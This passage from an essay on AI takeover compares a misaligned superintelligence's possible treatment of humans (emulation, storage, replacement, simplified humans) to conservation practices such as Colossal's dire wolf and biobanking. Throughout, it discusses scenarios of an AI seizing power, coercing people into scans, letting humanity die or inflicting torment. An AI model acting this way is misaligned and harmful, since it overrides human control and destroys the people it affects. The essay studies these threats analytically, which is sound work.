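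| A trillionth | $100 | Running the seed vault for less than an hour |

Humanity's wish to preserve other species is therefore much stronger than a weak preference in the sense used here. A billionth of people's income wouldn't pay even to keep the frozen samples cold. This supports Christiano's point that humans give up far more than a trillionth to preserve other species, but it makes human conduct a doubtful guide to how an AI that cares much less would act.

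A billionth of an AI's resources might be enough to preserve the whole Earth, whereas a billionth of ours wouldn't protect one sizeable forest. People who freeze seeds or cells instead of protecting habitat usually do so because habitat is expensive and they can't get enough of it. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources would have less need to choose between preserving the original and storing samples.

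Budgets also leave out most of the cost of protecting habitat. A government that protects a forest pays for rangers and gives up the timber, farmland and minerals. That loss resembles the delay an AI would accept by sparing people. Storing frozen cells doesn't prevent mining, and that may be a greater attraction than the low running costs.

The totals also don't show whether storage has displaced any habitat protection, because that depends on what people would have spent on habitat without it. In at least one older case, a substitute did displace habitat. In the 1930s the US government built the Grand Coulee Dam across the Columbia River, which shut salmon out of the whole river above it. The government then built hatcheries to make up for the lost fish. People accepted this substitute for a living river mainly because they wanted salmon to catch, and a hatchery supplies those about as well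 as a river does.

Conservation also has many kinds of supporters who want different things, including birdwatchers, hunters, tourists, churches, scientists and people who simply like knowing that wolves exist. Frozen samples might satisfy a geneticist, but they are no use to a birdwatcher, who can vote, sue or stop donating. Condors remain in the wild partly because people who would accept less have to bargain with people who wouldn't, whereas a single AI with one weak preference has nobody to bargain with.

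### A wolf with twenty edits

In April 2025 the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out at the end of the last ice age. The company's scientists had compared DNA from ancient remains with the DNA of gray wolves. They then edited a gray wolf's cells at 20 points in the genome and cloned the edited cells, using dogs as surrogate mothers. Kluger (2026), in *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest to Bring Back*, lists the traits they wanted, including size, muscle, tolerance of cold and a white coat.

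Many biologists denied that the three pups were dire wolves. Vincent Lynch, an evolutionary biologist quoted in National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026), calls what Colossal made "a genetically modified gray wolf". Colossal had said that gray wolves and dire wolves share 99.5 percent of their DNA, but in a genome of about 2.4 billion letters that leaves some 12 million differences, and the company had copied only a handful. Specialists on the dog family at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the global list of threatened species, concluded that the animals were neither dire wolves nor acceptable stand-ins.

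Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended calling the pups dire wolves by arguing that a species can be defined by how its members look and behave. Later in 2025, she said that the pups were cloned gray wolves with 20 edits and that nobody can bring back an identical copy of a lost species. The company's *Alignment of Colossal’s Dire Wolf De-Extinction Project with IUCN SSC Guiding Principles* uses the phrase "dire wolf proxy project".

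So the two sides largely agree about the animals but disagree about which features something needs to count as a dire wolf. An AI would face the same question about humans. Colossal chose features that its scientists could identify and that people would notice. Nobody alive has seen a dire wolf hunt or raise its young, so nobody can check whether the pups have inherited those behaviors. The pups resemble dire wolves much more than a pattern of stripes resembles a school bus, but the shortcut of copying recognizable features is similar.

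US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department administers most of the Endangered Species Act, welcomed the pups that same month. He complained that species almost never leave the endangered list and argued that innovation had done more for the country than regulation. He also told his staff that anyone in anguish about losing a species could now pick a favourite and call Colossal.

That is premise 2 of the cheapest-satisfier argument applied to wildlife. Burgum appeared to want species to exist and wasn't hostile to wolves. But if a company can supply a species on request, someone who only wants it to exist has less reason to accept the restrictions that protect it.

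In June 2026 the Department of the Interior and Colossal agreed to store genetic material from threatened species together. The department's *Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation of Imperiled Species Through Biobanking* (2026) presents this as support for recovery in the wild. Colossal's chief executive went further, promising "a permanent genetic backup" of the country's most endangered species, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Based Colossal and U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Launch BioVault Initiative*. The company wants samples from every species protected under the Endangered Species Act. Phelan's *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (2026) puts the total at 1,662 domestic and 638 foreign species, and Colossal has frozen material from about 200. The company also plans to make some of the cells suitable for genetic engineering, perhaps to help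 species adapt to a changing climate. This fits Soares's remark that people who preserved nature would also edit it.

Zimmer and Einhorn (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Preserve Cells and DNA of Imperiled Species*, report growing concern that genetic engineering and revived species will weaken support for protecting habitat from drilling and mining. The Trump administration was already rolling back protections on land and at sea in favour of oil, gas and commercial fishing.

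The timing doesn't prove that biobanks caused the rollback, since an administration that wants more drilling would probably loosen the rules anyway. But the cheapest-satisfier argument requires only that the substitute remove a reason for restraint, not that it be the motive. In the American case, the pressure for land came first, and de-extinction gave officials a way to say that nothing had to be lost.

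Conservationists haven't rejected the technology, and someone who thinks the wolves are misnamed can still want the cloning methods for ferrets. In September 2026 the IUCN's commission on species survival, which includes the specialists on the dog family, began a $4 million partnership with Colossal's charitable foundation (Colossal Biosciences, *IUCN Species Survival Commission and Colossal Foundation Launch $4 Million Partnership*, 2026). Under the IUCN's guidelines on de-extinction, such projects should complement ordinary conservation and not divert resources from it.

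The dire wolf is still a failure as a substitute. By December 2026 there were five, including two pups born that autumn, living on a secret, guarded reserve. National Geographic reports that Colossal doesn't plan to release them. All five come from two gray wolves, whereas the company's chief animal officer says the gold standard for a breeding population would be 50 founders. One of the five can't reproduce, and the rest are male.

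The precedent is weakest here because people have never had the choice a superintelligence would have, between keeping a wild species and making something that meets their wishes just as well for a thousandth of the resources. They protect wolves partly because they have no other way to get wolves. If Colossal could fill a valley with convincing animals and remove them whenever somebody wanted to build there, we would learn much more about how attached people are to the originals. Dire wolves were also already extinct when the company made its pups, and filling a gap is easier to accept than replacing something that still exists.

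### A species can survive without most of its members

Conservationists focus on populations rather than individual animals. They may know every condor by number and treat poisoned birds individually, but partly because only about 600 exist. When a species is common, they let its members die without much concern. They also kill animals to protect other species. New Zealand's government, for example, poisons stoats and possums to save native birds.

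If 50 founders are enough for a viable species, an AI that valued humanity only as a viable species could let more than 99.9999 percent of us die and still have everything it wanted. The condor programme began with fewer than 50 birds. Conservation is thus fairly good evidence that a powerful agent may go to some trouble to keep a species going, but it is also evidence against the hope that this would protect the members already alive.

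Conservation is poor evidence about an AI that cares about individuals or their wishes, because conservationists rarely have to consider what an animal thinks of their plans. A captured condor can struggle, but it can't object to captive breeding as a policy or ask when it may leave. Willa, a black-footed ferret cloned from frozen cells, had no opinion about whether a clone would be her. People would have opinions on these questions and express them, and human history has no example of how a far more powerful species responds when the creatures it is preserving can argue with it.

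## Which of these outcomes would be a catastrophe?

Conservationists usually consider a species saved if it still has a healthy population, even if every animal alive when they began protecting it has died. Few people would judge an AI takeover that way if they expected to die in it. People who think about the long-term future often use another standard, by which even an untouched Earth full of happy people could be a disaster.

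One could judge the outcome by any of these:

- **Survival:** the people alive when the AI takes power go on living.
- **Continuation:** humanity goes on in some form, whoever belongs to it.
- **Potential:** humanity, or whatever it turns into, can still achieve most of what it might have achieved.
- **Welfare:** the beings that exist afterwards have good lives.

The table applies these standards to five things an AI might do. It assumes that emulations are conscious, and that the AI uses all but a billionth of its resources for goals that people would consider worthless.

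| What the AI does | Survival | Continuation | Potential | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emulates people who agree to it | Yes, if they would still accept it on reflection | Yes | Almost all lost | Could be good |
| Emulates people without asking | Only for those who would accept it on reflection | Yes | Almost all lost | Could be good or terrible |
| Stores everyone's mind and never runs any | No | No | Lost | Nobody has a life |
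| Lets everyone die and makes new simulated people | No | Yes, on a broad definition | Almost all lost | Could be very good |
| Lets everyone die and keeps simplified humans content | No | Doubtful | Almost all lost | Disputed |

Storing minds forever is the only one of the five outcomes that is a catastrophe by every standard. Someone who cares only about humanity's potential would see little difference among the five, but someone who wants to live would care a great deal which one the AI chose.

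### What counts as death

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation is the same person as the original. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, counts it as a death if an AI emulates someone without their consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. They might object because they think the scan killed them, or because they hate what happened afterwards. He also counts it as a death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

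On this definition, an AI could scan Maria and her neighbour with the same machine and kill only Maria. That sounds odd, but the definition avoids imposing one theory of survival on everybody. It is harder to decide whose reflection counts. Maria might have objected to the scan however long she thought about it, while her emulation might be glad it happened after a pleasant year in a simulated world. Since the AI controls what that year is like, it would be safer to go by what Maria would have concluded before the scan. Greenblatt calls it messy when someone accepts an emulation only afterwards.

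Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. An AI that prevented all births would therefore cause extinction even if it killed nobody, as long as people still died of old age. An AI that killed everyone except one willing emulation would not cause extinction under this definition. Greenblatt doesn't count humans the AI might make later who don't come from the people now living.

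Those later humans matter a great deal in the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. A comment under it describes a stingy superintelligence that skips emulation and restarts humanity when convenient. It would recreate people from genetic data, restore their culture from internet archives, and use AIs posing as humans to make up the first society. The comment accepts that this would kill everyone now alive but says it would preserve "the future of humanity". The essay defines that future as all the developments and minds that originate in today's civilisation, which might eventually include no biological humans. By that definition the restart would be an interruption, though Greenblatt would count it as an extinction.

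Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what we take humanity to be depends on what we value about humans, and often determines whether we ought to prevent its extinction. If we value our biological species, people regrown from genomes would continue it, but emulations wouldn't. If we value the memories and relationships people have now, emulations would preserve far more of them than regrown people could.

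### Consent when the alternative is dying

One reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that consent to emulation would mean much after a takeover. An AI might manoeuvre people into choosing between dying, living at some modest standard, and being emulated with a standard of living 1,000 times higher. The reader expected most people to choose emulation on reflection, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". The reader thought that most people, with their present beliefs, would still consider emulation closer to death than to survival, and wondered whether a poll could settle this.

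Greenblatt replied that counting every emulation without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates. He may be right about the number of deaths, but his reply doesn't settle what counts as real consent.

A patient who agrees to dangerous surgery to avoid dying of cancer has consented, since the surgeon didn't cause the cancer. Someone who hands over their wallet at gunpoint hasn't consented, because the robber created the danger. An AI that offers to scan people while its own factories are boiling the oceans is in the robber's position. It could shelter everyone instead, and by Greenblatt's estimates this would probably delay it by less than a month. If an asteroid that the AI couldn't stop were about to hit the Earth, its offer would be much more like the surgeon's.

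But a coerced scan isn't necessarily a death. If Maria's neighbour believes that people survive emulation, and would still believe it after long reflection, the AI has forced him out of his body without killing him. An AI could do this to much of humanity without adding to the death toll.

### Losing the future

An existential catastrophe is usually defined by what humanity loses in the long run, not by how many people die. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A superintelligence built on Earth is itself Earth-originating intelligent life, so it could kill every human without annihilating such life. Whether this would permanently and drastically curtail that life's potential depends on what we think it could have become.

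Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. As *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains, his definition leaves room for successors beyond *Homo sapiens*, and he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. Emulations and newly made simulated people could also respond to moral reasons. If either group inherited the galaxies, humanity's potential might be intact, even if everyone now alive had died.

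In the five cases, the AI keeps the galaxies. Soares and Yudkowsky say in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would be "a cosmic-scale tragedy" for humanity to lose all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe and end up in a terrarium, even if the people in it were happy. Greenblatt, who is much more hopeful about survival, also expects the future to be much less good if misaligned AIs take over. He and Soares disagree about how many people would die, but agree that humanity would lose control of its future.

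People may hardly feel the loss. A billionth of the resources would be about twenty galaxies. At 50 billion stars per galaxy, that is 125 stars for each person now alive, more than anyone could use up in an ordinary lifetime. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that life on a small allotment could be very good, because a superintelligence would have no use for human labour and could provide excellent living conditions with little matter. But people who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the AI would not have enough resources. After the stars burn out, a civilisation with less matter and energy would also have to shrink or end sooner.

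Stored minds show that potential can also be hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by how an event changes our prospects. Those who look at prospects can measure lost potential or lost expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an AI stores everyone, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will later wake them and give them the universe. One could say that humanity's potential still exists, since the minds and the galaxies are still there. But the expected value of humanity's future is a millionth of what it would be if the AI were certain to wake them and give them the universe.

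The potential might also survive in the AI's own civilisation. Commenting on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano summarises a view he associates with Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Rich Sutton. On this view, humans have benefited from past changes in values that their ancestors would sometimes have opposed, so we shouldn't accept any sacrifice to ensure that human values win. Stories about AIs filling space with paperclips make this sound absurd only because they assume that whatever an AI builds will be sterile. If its civilisation turned out to be rich and interesting, a takeover might preserve much of the future's value, though it would still be a catastrophe for anyone it killed.

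### Hard drives and ordinary lives

In May 2024, MIRI, the institute where Soares and Yudkowsky work, published its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024). This led to an online argument about whether MIRI should say that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. Critics thought MIRI hadn't defended this claim against the best objections. Kaj Sotala, who took part, expected most reasonable people to dismiss the distinction as nitpicking, because they would think it no better for some humans to exist only as brain scans that could be subjected to any cruelty than for everybody to die.

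Habryka thought the distinction mattered if the alternative was that humans got a solar system or two and had decent lives. Another participant replied that losing all but one part in 10^23 of the resources that could support life and happiness was extremely close to losing everything. Habryka wasn't so sure, because he felt very differently about all the stars exploding than about the Earth exploding, and he wasn't confident enough about ethics to dismiss the difference.

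One commenter thought people were picturing different things when they said an AI might be a bit nice. Some pictured human brain states stored on a hard drive in case aliens wanted to buy them. Others pictured a violent coup in which some people might die, after which the rest lived normally on Earth under surveillance, perhaps no worse off than before. For longtermists, who think the far future matters most, these outcomes may be about equally bad, because humanity loses the galaxies either way. The commenter expected the average person to find storage on a hard drive far more alarming, and not necessarily for bad reasons.

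People also differ in how much they value additional resources, and this explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the reachable universe contains 10^21 stars, or 20 billion galaxies of 50 billion stars each. If someone values the future strictly in proportion to how many stars humanity gets, keeping the Sun is worth 10^-21 of a perfect future, and the hard drive is worth nothing. If someone else gives 1 percent of their concern to whether the people now alive have decent lives, ordinary life on Earth is worth about 0.01 of a perfect future, or 10^19 times as much. So even a longtermist who cares slightly about living people has a strong reason to distinguish the two outcomes, though they can still consider both catastrophes.

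### Outcomes worse than death

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, asked Christiano why a slightly kind AI couldn't also be slightly cruel. He objected that people discussing slight kindness were overlooking the worst possibilities. From a purely selfish point of view, he thought he might prefer a misaligned AI to kill everyone. He would then take his chances with any copies of himself elsewhere in the multiverse, though he admitted he was very confused about how to think about this.

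Dai worried that readers would take Christiano to mean that misaligned AI had a 50 percent chance of killing them and a 50 percent chance of giving them a long, happy life. Someone who would otherwise die of old age might find that gamble acceptable. Christiano answered that he had said humanity would lose control of the future, and that a 50 percent chance of dying was practically as alarming as a 95 percent chance. Another commenter suggested that the two were imagining different gambles. A 50 percent chance of extinction is plainly unacceptable if the alternative is mere survival, but the exact odds matter much more if the alternative is utopia.

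Suppose a person values death at 0, a long and happy life at 1, and prolonged torment at −10. If survival leads to either the happy life or the torment, it is worse than death on average when the chance of torment is more than one in eleven. The −10 is arbitrary, and some people would choose a far more negative number. Survival alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because an AI that kept eight billion people alive in misery would meet it.

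Emulation makes the danger of torture worse. A tortured body eventually dies, but an AI could restart an emulation as often as it liked, slow it down or run many copies.

Christiano thought cruelty was unlikely to arise by itself, because an AI gains nothing from spite during training. Dai replied that it might arise if developers trained AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or tried to teach them a sense of justice, which can include a wish to punish. Greenblatt considered active motives to harm humans unlikely, but mentioned threats as another possible cause. An AI, or somebody paying it, might hurt people to put pressure on a third party who cares about them.

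The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI that absorbed a little of every idea it encountered would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless it favoured the ideas people speak fondly of. The abundance of kindness in human writing therefore seems insufficient reason to expect a kind AI. But training does favour the things people approve of, which gives some reason to expect more kindness than cruelty. Nobody knows how large the difference would be, and for an AI that cares only slightly about anything human, that difference could matter more than the total amount of care.

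### Happy replacements

Some people would not regret a future of digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that some digital minds could get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources, because they could experience more in the same amount of time, need less to support them and feel more intense pleasure than any human has. If such minds matter morally, a future with enormous numbers of them could be extraordinarily good.

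On Bostrom's figures, a billionth of the AI's resources could support 10^49 emulated lives. Someone who judges outcomes by their total happiness would consider eight billion deaths a tiny loss next to that. The same person should be appalled by what the AI does with the rest, because its total resources could have supported 10^58 lives. So the usual welfare argument for replacement also makes the AI's other goals look disastrous, unless they happen to produce good lives too.

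One reader of Greenblatt's notes went further, suggesting that if matter can support vastly more life as computers than as human bodies, humanity itself might, after enough reflection, prefer a universe without biological humans. The reader called this somewhat heretical but wasn't convinced it was wrong. Greenblatt asked in return whether humans who met aliens that wanted to stay on their own planet would do something to them that the aliens considered as bad as being killed. Another commenter suspected that humans might upload the aliens anyway, because the benefits would be so large.

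Carlsmith points out that an ethics based only on the best arrangement of matter gives existing creatures almost no protection. If we judge outcomes only by adding up welfare, we treat people the same way an AI would if the cheapest-satisfier argument is right.

But a good future for digital minds doesn't require anyone to die. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to the more efficient digital minds, or 99.99 percent to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare would find the split 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. Most humans might find it over 90 percent as good as keeping everything themselves, since even a small share of such a wealthy civilisation would make them rich.

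That 0.01 percent is 100,000 times the billionth in the main example, and sheltering everyone would use only 15 trillionths of the cosmic endowment. An AI that killed humanity to make room for happier minds would therefore add only a trivial proportion to the number of happy lives. A strict utilitarian could still point out that this tiny fraction could support an immense number of lives. But anyone who gives some weight to the view that killing people wrongs them, whatever its effect on the total number of happy lives, has good reason to prefer the split.

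### Contentment with most of the person missing

The case for digital minds is weakest when the AI has simplified them, because it would choose what to leave out based on its own preferences rather than on what makes a life good. If it wants beings that sound content, it might remove memory, friendship and the ability to want a different life without noticing that anything was lost.

Simplifying humans might remove conscious experience altogether. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a future society with great economic and technological achievements in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If the simplified humans weren't conscious either, the AI would have created no happy lives, even if they often said cheerful things.

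If simplified humans have experiences, people will disagree about how good their lives are. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could call a simplified human's life excellent. Someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want might agree, if the AI had made beings that wanted only what they already had. Many other people would say that a good life also needs knowledge, real relationships and some achievement. For the same reason, they would say that something terrible had happened to a brain-damaged adult who was perfectly happy playing with a spoon all day, even though the pleasure was real.

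A person with all their abilities could also live among people who lack them. *Varieties of doom* describes living in a terrarium run by an AI called CelestAI, where everyone you interact with may be the AI in disguise. An AI that wanted Maria to be happy could emulate her in full but only imitate her family convincingly, because that would take far less computation than emulating them too. Maria might never find out. By the standard of welfare, the AI would clearly have harmed her family by letting them die, but whether it harmed Maria depends on whether a relationship has to be real to be good for her.

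A more hopeful commenter accepted that an AI might have a strange idea of what is valuable about humans and make beings that took that idea to extremes, but was willing to bet that they would still be people in the ways that matter. That could be true if the AI valued something such as curiosity or love, which may need most of a human mind. It is much less likely if the AI valued praise, because a very small program can produce that.
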